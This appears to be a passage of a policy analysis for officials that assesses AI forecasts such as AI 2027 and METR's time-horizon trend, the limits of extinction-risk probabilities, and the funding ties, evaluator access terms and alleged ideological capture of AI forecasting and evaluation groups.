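*AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers for parts of it to be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Both men helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own predictions.

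They got the 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of AI progress than what the models can do.

The ten-point difference shifts the predicted dates by several months. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI advance from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this becomes 32 to 51 months, so the transition runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it runs from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power to grow more slowly in future and, after adjusting for this, put the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

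Some of the scenario's individual predictions are easy to check. It predicted that the leading AI company would reach $18 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, a valuation OpenAI didn't reach until October.

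Other results depend heavily on which version of a forecast is used for comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of their forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve they originally published, which contained an error. An official who wants to know whether the model was reasonable might use the first figure, but a test of what the group told the public should use the second, because readers in 2025 saw the published curve.

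The prediction about "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software, has no measured outcome. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the authors lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025. They then compared their original prediction with their own new estimate for the end of the year. In a comment on an outside review at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that uplift scored only 17% mostly because of this revision, not because AI had improved so slowly. The score is therefore weak evidence of how much AI actually sped up research.

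The qualitative marks are the least reliable, since the authors had to decide whether a paragraph "seems correct". They admit that one long passage was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it. They also record a clear miss on the size of the leading company's lead. The scenario put it three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they now estimate that the top American companies are no more than two months apart.

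*AI 2027* drew its credibility partly from a forecast of the next five years of AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen.

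Even with these misses, the forecast was impressive. But many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and readers mostly remember the ones who turned out to be right, so an official should look at all of someone's predictions, not only the famous one. The biographies that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with *AI 2027* include stronger evidence, Lifland's first-place rank on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. An outside organisation kept that score, which includes his failures as well as his successes.

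### METR's trend nine months later

METR's seven-month doubling time also implies forecasts that outsiders can check. When METR posted its study in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model on its chart, with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in the January 2026 figures. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after it. Seven months is about 213 days, so the trend predicts a horizon of

60 × 2^(273/213) = 146 minutes

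METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The prediction was below even the bottom of that interval, so the trend was too slow.

The miss is less certain than it looks. If METR's March 2026 correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's whole interval by the full 20%, the bottom of the interval would fall to 136 minutes and the prediction would be just inside it. If the prediction starts from o3's 121 minutes in April instead, the same doubling time gives 249 minutes by late November, well within the original interval. The seven-month trend and the 320 minutes also come from different sets of tasks. But METR's refitted trend since 2023, which doesn't depend on just two models, also suggests that the original forecast was too slow for this period.

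In 2025 METR had also warned that a trend based only on 2024 and 2025 data would be much faster. A doubling time of four months predicts about 280 minutes by late November, which is close to what METR measured. METR deserves credit for the warning, but a group that publishes both a slow trend and a fast one can point to whichever turns out right. To test the forecast fairly, an official should write down which one was the headline at the time. In this case it was a doubling time of seven months.

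Nine months of data also can't confirm a five-year forecast. AI will reach month-long tasks before METR's original date if the horizon keeps doubling faster than every seven months, but if progress slows in 2027, the original forecast could still turn out about right even though it underestimated progress in its first year.

### Probabilities that nobody can score

Some of the most influential forecasts about AI are probabilities that it will cause human extinction. Nobody will be able to score such a forecast if it comes true. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities, because forecasters have no similar past cases or reliable theory to work from and can offer only personal judgement. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's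 risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts.

Those judgements differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor say a government needs to be able to justify its decisions to those who lose out, such as companies it stops from releasing their models, and that it can't do so with a number nobody can explain.

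Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' past records may not help an official choose between these numbers, because skill at forecasting elections, say, may not carry over to something so different. They add that ordinary scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million. If it doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is only 0.0001. Saying 61% instead of 60% about something that does happen reduces the penalty by 0.0079, enough to make up for 79 exaggerations of that size.

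Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine two forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a trillion questions to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates tiny risks.

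That conclusion is too strong. Most of those trillion questions are needed because one forecaster may get easier questions than the other. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough. A simple check of calibration can need far fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate ones would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

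Nobody has a large set of past events that resemble extinction from AI, so the more serious argument for trusting these forecasts is that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and views on long-term risks. The tournament had only 38 short-range questions, so chance could have hidden a weak correlation. Even so, a group's correct forecasts about benchmarks in 2025 aren't good evidence for its estimate of extinction by 2100. The same applies to a sceptic who was right about hydrogen.

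People who run forecasting tournaments accept part of this criticism. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Tetlock later co-founded FRI.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* replies that probabilities are still clearer than words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Probabilities also let people track how opinions change and say in advance what would change their minds. The essay gives the example of someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid, which this person considers 1% likely. These numbers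 contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the person's total estimate. The mistake still supports the essay's argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely" each time.

The strongest reply is that officials can't avoid making some assumption about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and say that restrictions would probably increase the danger. Aryeh Englander objected, in a comment at AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is tiny, but someone else could equally ask for policies that help if it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has the burden of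 proof. Many officials share that political principle, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of forecasting.

An official can use uncertain estimates without choosing one. Suppose a policy costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The policy is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. If nearly all reasonable estimates are above 0.1%, the official doesn't need to know which is right. If they fall on both sides of it, the official can't decide from the forecast and has to justify the policy in another way.

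Narayanan and Kapoor have no such objection to forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects. They accept a good record on these as evidence of future skill, provided that the milestone is clearly defined and matters outside the test.

### Accuracy and usefulness

In a fair comparison, good amateur forecasters did 10% better than intelligence analysts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Officials may have heard that the advantage was 30%. IFP traces that claim to an unpublished study that found a 35% difference but used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. Leech and Yagudin still think the best forecasters have a small advantage over experts, and that a combination of the two is probably best. In one project on 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert,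 and experts with forecasting experience did best.

They advise policymakers to keep track records, state their confidence as numbers in memos, poll colleagues anonymously and consider hiring outside forecasters. Yagudin co-leads a forecasting group, so he has an interest in the last suggestion, though the essay's main finding makes his field look less impressive. The essay also gives a reason to want more than accuracy. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, reportedly said that some of the most useful material he received during the COVID-19 pandemic was a qualitative explanation of what was happening, not forecasts.

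*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 EA Forum post by a former top-ranked user of the prediction market Manifold, estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. It argues that they have little to show for the money and compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a tool whose fans keep looking for a problem to solve. FRI's chief executive replied that its research had informed some very important decisions, but that most of the details were confidential. He pointed to public citations, but said that he shared many of the concerns and was very unsure whether the work would have enough impact in future.

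A commenter called the defence of forecasting circular because most of the people who vouch for its importance work in the field. The criticism is fair when applied to impact, since confidential successes can't persuade outsiders. It doesn't apply to accuracy, which anyone can check, but a forecast's accuracy doesn't show how much influence it had.

The confidentiality also makes it hard to know whether any official body checks a group's record before citing it. Agencies seldom publish how they chose a source, so they could be checking in private. The best-documented example of a government scoring forecasters is the tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began in 2010 to find good methods and people. Leech and Yagudin call for track records, but their advice doesn't show that officials keep them.

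An official could start with a page for each group that lists every dated prediction in its headline documents, the publication date, the outcome, who judged the outcome, and the forecast from extending a simple trend. The official should choose the predictions before looking up the results. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would fill such a page quickly but would not provide a score for forecasts about 2040.

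## Ties to donors, effective altruism and AI companies

Officials who can't wait for a track record may instead ask who paid for a forecast and whom its authors know. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could sway a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. The main kinds bias results in different directions, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

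| Tie | How it could bias a result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Grant from a foundation | The group avoids findings that would upset its main donor | Several large donors, so that the group could survive losing one |
| Paid work for an AI company | The group softens a score, or the client sees the test in advance | A contract that guarantees publication and early disclosure |
| A donor's shares in an AI company | The group's income may rise and fall with the company's value | A second check by someone with different funding |
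| The group's own AI shares | Predictions of fast progress may raise the value of its savings | Selling the shares |
| Free access to AI models | The company can withdraw access after a bad result | Paying for public models and reporting any refusals |
| Past or future jobs | Staff go easy on old colleagues or a possible employer | A waiting period, and no leftover shares |
| Family and friendship | Staff take a friend's word or avoid embarrassing them | Keeping those staff off the assessment |

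### Where the money comes from

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of at least $70,000, nearly always with the amount. The listed amounts since 2022 total about $50 million. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%, including a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. These figures leave out small donations and fees, but Epoch would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving.

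Epoch has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, often for a fee. Its other clients and partners include the UK science department, the EU AI Office and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. It names the projects but not the fees, so outsiders can't compare its income from the companies with its income from donors. Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a project, and that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients.

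Epoch invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor shares. The shares should gain value if AI advances quickly, which is when Epoch's work matters most. This is sensible budgeting, but it also gives Epoch a reason to want investors to expect fast progress. Epoch doesn't publish the size of the holding, so outsiders can't tell how strong that reason is.

METR names donors but not the amounts they gave. The named donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. Coefficient Giving isn't on the list, but the list ends with "many others", so it may still have donated. METR's *How we protect confidential information*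 (2026) says the group sorts information, including details of its funding, into six levels of secrecy.

METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI company staff. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The wording doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares.

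The AI Futures Project has sought donations, and Metaculus sells forecasting services. Coefficient Giving also funded FRI's expert panel, so an official who checks Epoch's trends against FRI's survey is comparing work that uses different methods but shares some funding.

### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, far more than any earlier model, and Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing who was funding it.

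Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the site that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

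The late disclosure was a failure even if OpenAI kept its promise. Some contributors might have refused to help an AI company if they had known. Readers of the o3 announcement also needed to know that OpenAI had commissioned the test whose score it was reporting.

Earlier disclosure would not have made the score reliable, because a company can use a test to choose between versions of a model without training on it, and this tends to raise the final score. The held-back problems are a better safeguard. If a model does much worse on them than on the others, it has probably benefited from the company's access. An official can ask Epoch for both scores.

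Epoch AI now promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It lists its original FrontierMath contract with OpenAI and two further FrontierMath projects with the company in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. OpenAI may well be good at finding errors in mathematics problems, but it has an interest in which answers Epoch marks as correct.

### METR and the Anthropic shares

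On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading AI companies to give teams of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei names METR as an example of a suitable group and commits Anthropic to the plan.

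Two days later Bass (2026), who writes on the newsletter site Substack, posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. He claimed that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll". He argued that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, had put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7 billion into his foundation, Good Ventures. Because Good Ventures supports the organisations that fund METR, Bass said, METR cannot let Anthropic fail.

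Barrabi (2026), *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, published in the New York Post on 15 September, traced METR's origins to leading figures in effective altruism and described METR as an outside team that could regulate AI. Amodei had proposed access and reporting, not regulatory power, and not for METR alone.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz as saying that the couple's Anthropic shares are entirely in their foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Protos did not verify Bass's claims. It found that the latest Good Ventures tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, because the filing groups private investments together.

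The stake's value is less certain. Forbes put it at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that the stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is 0.8% of the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, so he treats the highest possible value as the actual one. His claim that the shares grew from $500 million to $7.7 billion also compares an ordinary estimate with a maximum.

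Bass also says the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures reported assets of $10.1 billion. If that total values the Anthropic shares at $500 million, revaluing them at the highest estimate, $7.7 billion, would raise the total to $17.3 billion, and the shares would be about 45% of it. So even at that value they may not be a majority, though the foundation's other assets could also have changed.

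Bass's post doesn't show how much of this money reaches METR. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving as a donor, and some of its donors, such as Longview Philanthropy, pool money from many people. A more direct link between an Anthropic investor and METR is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR thanks for recommending grants to it. Much of the money that the fund directs comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was among Anthropic's first investors. METR doesn't say how much it received from these grants.

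METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* adds that it takes no compensation for risk assessments. If this is true, the "payroll" claim is wrong. These statements don't address the charge about donors' shares, which METR could settle only by publishing amounts and asking its large donors what they own.

Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive might be. If a damning METR report cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, a $7.7 billion stake would lose $770 million. If the foundation gave away 5% of its assets a year, its grants would fall by about $39 million. If 2% of those grants reached METR through other organisations, METR would lose less than $1 million a year, which is little for a group that raised $71 million in six months. The loss would matter only if METR relied on the foundation for much of its budget, or if the donor punished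 it by stopping its grants.

By that measure Epoch is much more exposed than METR, because it gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied to Bass that the shares did not literally go to his organisation, and Protos notes that it is legally separate from Good Ventures. But Good Ventures is its founding partner, so a large fall in Good Ventures' wealth could still leave Coefficient Giving with less to give.

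The direction of any bias depends on what the research measures. A long time horizon for a Claude model makes Anthropic look valuable and AI look more alarming, so a donor who owned Anthropic shares and worried about AI might welcome it for both reasons. If a report assessed whether Anthropic's safeguards work, the donor would have a financial reason to prefer a reassuring answer, but a wish to raise money for AI safety would be a reason to prefer a frightening one. Bass treats the two motives as one, but they partly cancel out in a safety assessment.

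METR's conduct offers weak evidence against favouritism. It published the correction that lowered recent time-horizon estimates, along with its remaining doubts about the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR challenged the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. An evaluator that favoured Anthropic but wanted to look strict could have reached the same verdict as a fair one.

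Bass also accuses Anthropic's donors of paying for alarming news. His main example is the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Protos reports that Tarbell received $3.7 million from Coefficient Giving in two awards. It also reports that Tarbell acknowledges getting most of its funding from this donor as of 2025 but says donors don't control its reporting. If an article that Tarbell supported repeats an Epoch trend, officials should not count the article as separate confirmation.

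### Access, jobs and friendships

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. If a company stopped supplying tokens, METR could still buy access to its public models but not to its unreleased ones, so this tie matters most for the early warnings that governments value most.

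The terms of access determine what an evaluator can tell the public. METR did its early pilot work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that these pilots should not be called audits.

The October 2026 agreement with Anthropic is much stronger. Six METR employees now have desks and company computers, and can use internal systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the removed material. The agreement was hard to reach. Reuters reported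 the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. An official who reads that "independent experts reviewed" a model therefore has to find out the terms of the review.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas, as SE Gyges points out, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even when its contract guarantees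 the right to publish.

Jobs at AI companies create a similar pressure. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and her staff include former employees of those companies and of Anthropic. Their experience helps them ask the right questions, and Barnes says METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at an AI company. A possible future job may influence them more than a past one. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim likens the movement of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. He reports that a junior economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. METR could require departing staff to wait before joining a company they had assessed, but this would make hiring harder.

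The personal ties are close. Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, according to the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. Amodei and Christiano were then advising Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy at the time. Christiano later ran the research centre where METR began.

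METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges credits METR for its candour but argues that accountants' rules would probably require it to withdraw. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

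That standard is reasonable for the six people inside Anthropic, but less so for a whole organisation where one researcher has a friend at a company. METR already partly separates the team, since even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but to protect the findings as well, METR would need to keep people with close ties off the team and say publicly that it had done so.

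### What official disclosure rules cover

Official conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover the interests of the person who gives advice, and sometimes those of their family or employer. A donor's shareholding is a less direct interest.

Under the US House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule, witnesses from outside government must disclose any hearing-related federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. A METR witness would therefore have to disclose recent support from Britain's AI Security Institute. An Epoch witness wouldn't have to disclose a fee from OpenAI, because OpenAI isn't a government, and neither witness would have to disclose a donor's shareholdings.

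Federal advisory committees must have a fair balance of views and protection from undue influence by special interests. Experts who join as temporary government employees are also subject to a criminal conflict-of-interest law, which treats the financial interests of a spouse, minor child or employer as the expert's own. An Epoch employee might therefore need a waiver before advising on a decision that directly affected companies in Epoch's portfolio, even if the holding was small, whereas a METR employee wouldn't need one because of a donor's shares, however large the holding. The law doesn't cover committee members who represent an outside group.

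Article 68 of the EU AI Act sets up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. Its experts must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests. "Independent" is broad enough for the AI Office to ask whether an expert's salary depends on donations from an AI provider's shareholder, but the article doesn't mention donors. METR has a contract with the AI Office, so a panel member from METR would be advising one of METR's clients, which is a separate problem.

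British MPs must declare relevant interests when they take part in a select committee, and the committee's specialist advisers declare theirs. Members can ask witnesses who funds them and what those funders own, but they have to think to ask.

Disclosure rules for medical research are more detailed, but they still don't cover donors. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* explains that researchers on projects funded by the US Public Health Service must disclose financial interests related to their professional responsibilities. ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) Policy* counts consulting fees, shares and patent income among these interests, and requires staff to report those of their spouses and dependent children too. Under the same rules, METR's evaluators would have to disclose any Anthropic shares, but its donors would not.

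Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This standard also leaves out donors' holdings, so METR can meet it even if its donors own equity in a company it evaluates.

Anthropic has filed the documents for a public share sale, and going public may reveal more than any of these rules. A prospectus generally has to name only top managers, directors, selling shareholders and holders of more than 5%, so it could omit a stake of 0.8%. But the Good Ventures tax filing already lists hundreds of public stocks by name, so Anthropic should appear there too if the foundation keeps its shares after the company goes public.

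Before relying on a forecast, an official can ask the group that produced it for its five largest sources of income, with amounts, and for any stakes those donors hold in the companies it studies. If the group doesn't know about the stakes, it can ask the donors.

### Company money and government money

Replacing philanthropic funding wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has a more direct financial reason to please Anthropic than any documented for METR. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled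 or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

The argument for having AI companies pay evaluators is reasonable. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) maintains that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Companies already pay their financial auditors, and fees would make evaluators less dependent on a few rich donors. But financial auditors work under legal standards and can lose their licence, while no standards yet cover what embedded evaluators may see or must report, as Stanciuc notes. Pooled funding, in which companies pay into a common fund and somebody else chooses the evaluator, would remove the most obvious pressure.

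Government funding moves the power to stop paying from a company to a ministry. A government that wanted to attract AI companies, or to justify a new regulator, would also prefer certain results. But public money usually comes with published awards and written conflict-of-interest rules, which make the tie easier to find.

Disclosure can only reveal ties. This can correct a false claim, such as the one about METR's payroll, and help an official see which result a funder would have liked. It can't show whether the researchers produced that result. A lack of visible ties doesn't show that a group is right either, because some of the most confident forecasters have no funding.

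Ties deserve the most weight where outsiders can't check the work. Anyone can rerun METR's time-horizon calculations, so an official who suspects a bias towards Anthropic can look for it in the data or compare the ranking with tests by a government institute. But METR's judgement of Anthropic's internal safeguards is based on documents that almost nobody else is allowed to read. An official has little besides the evaluators' independence by which to judge that work, so it's reasonable to ask METR for more than a list of donors without amounts.

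## Accusations of ideological capture and partisan bias

Some critics would distrust the forecasting groups even if every donor sold its AI shares. They argue that the forecasters, their funders and some of the people who brief officials share one worldview, so officials receive beliefs presented as evidence. The usual name for this is ideological capture, a term that covers three different charges, each of which needs its own evidence.

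| Charge | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs skew the findings | Errors that mostly exaggerate AI's progress; unwelcome results kept unpublished | Errors in the other direction; published results that disappoint the group's supporters |
| A funded network controls what officials hear | Offices that change their position after taking on a funded adviser; critics who can't get a meeting | Officials who choose their advisers, know who pays them and also hear from opponents |
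| The research serves one party | Findings that shift when power changes hands, or that only one party can use | Politicians from both parties using the same findings |

One of these accusations can be true of a group when the others are false. For example, Epoch's chip counts could be accurate and still take up time a minister should have spent on another AI problem.

### Whether shared beliefs skew the findings

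*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how the AI safety community, especially the part rooted in effective altruism, develops and spreads its ideas. The researchers observed online forums, prize competitions and forecasting platforms. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, they described a close-knit network with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and an outsized influence on policy. They also identified a risk of "monoculture", in which people who share assumptions check one another's work and miss the same mistakes.

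An ethnography like this can explain how a mistaken belief might survive in a community, but it can't show that a particular forecast is wrong. It is still a good reason not to treat several groups as independent witnesses. Suppose that each group's forecast of a date contains one error that all the groups share and another that is its own. If the typical sizes of these errors (their standard deviations) are τ and σ, the typical error in the average of n forecasts is

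√(τ² + σ²/n)

In an invented example where forecasts have a shared error of three years and a separate error of four, a single group is typically off by five years, and the average of five groups by about 3.5. If the groups shared no error, averaging would cut the typical error to about 2.2 years. As long as they all make the same assumption, adding more groups can never bring it below three years. Agreement among five like-minded groups is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem to an official.

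It is harder to establish how like-minded the groups are. The researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres place effective altruism in a larger family of beliefs they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism gives top priority to protecting future generations. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) describes the family as a spectrum of techno-utopian beliefs. Forecasters who already expect superhuman AI as part of their worldview may need too little evidence to believe that it is close.

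But an official can't infer a person's views on AI from the effective altruist label. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, says he has never been an AI "doomer" and has often criticised others in the movement for paying too much attention to extinction. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement. Of these, 61% wanted to spend its resources on reducing the present suffering of people and animals, and only 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer adds that concern about AI has grown a lot since. The survey covers the whole movement, and the people who go to work on AI forecasts are presumably those most worried about AI.

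Critics put FRI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in the same network, but their published dates are about 20 years apart. FRI's median expert gave 2050 for AGI, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted estimate is that superintelligence, a much more demanding milestone, will arrive by about 2030. FRI was reporting its panel's views, not its staff's, so the gap doesn't prove that the two groups think differently. It does show that FRI publishes forecasts that make AI seem less urgent, even though it shares a major funder with much of the AI safety field.

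The groups' errors don't fit the charge well either. METR's original trend and the surveys of forecasters mostly underestimated AI's progress, while *AI 2027* and METR's curve-fitting mistake exaggerated it. METR also published the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, a result that doesn't help anyone trying to cause alarm.

These are only partial tests. AI advanced quickly in this period, so almost any cautious forecast would have been too low, and the same forecasters might overestimate progress if it slowed. Some of the overly cautious forecasts came from superforecasters with no particular tie to the movement. The errors are evidence against deliberate exaggeration, but weaker evidence against a shared assumption that fails under conditions that haven't yet occurred.

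Beliefs can also affect what a group decides to measure, and accuracy scores won't show this. METR tests AI on long software tasks partly because it worries about AI that can act by itself and speed up AI research. Someone who worried mainly about unfair welfare decisions would have built a different test. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a similar complaint. The organisation, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on AGI. It argues that effective altruism and longtermism have gaps when applied to AI's social and political effects, and that they receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

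METR's numbers can be correct even if AlgorithmWatch's objection is right. A labour ministry can accept that time horizons have grown as METR reports and still ask why it has a monthly chart of software skills but nothing similar on, say, automated hiring. The remedy is to fund the missing measurement and keep the existing one.

To address errors inside the community, the code of conduct in *Epistemic Norms* would require researchers to publish their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of red-teaming, a deliberate search for faults. Outsiders could then challenge the claims of even a very close-knit community. METR already does some of this by making data public. An official who suspects a shared blind spot can go further and ask a sceptic to choose the tasks before anyone knows how the AI models will do on them.

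### Whether a funded network controls what officials hear

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarises the findings, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation. All three had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, an influential Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, state and homeland security departments and for two committees that help write AI rules.

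The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay such fellows' salaries. Many of Politico's sources still called it a conflict of interest. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

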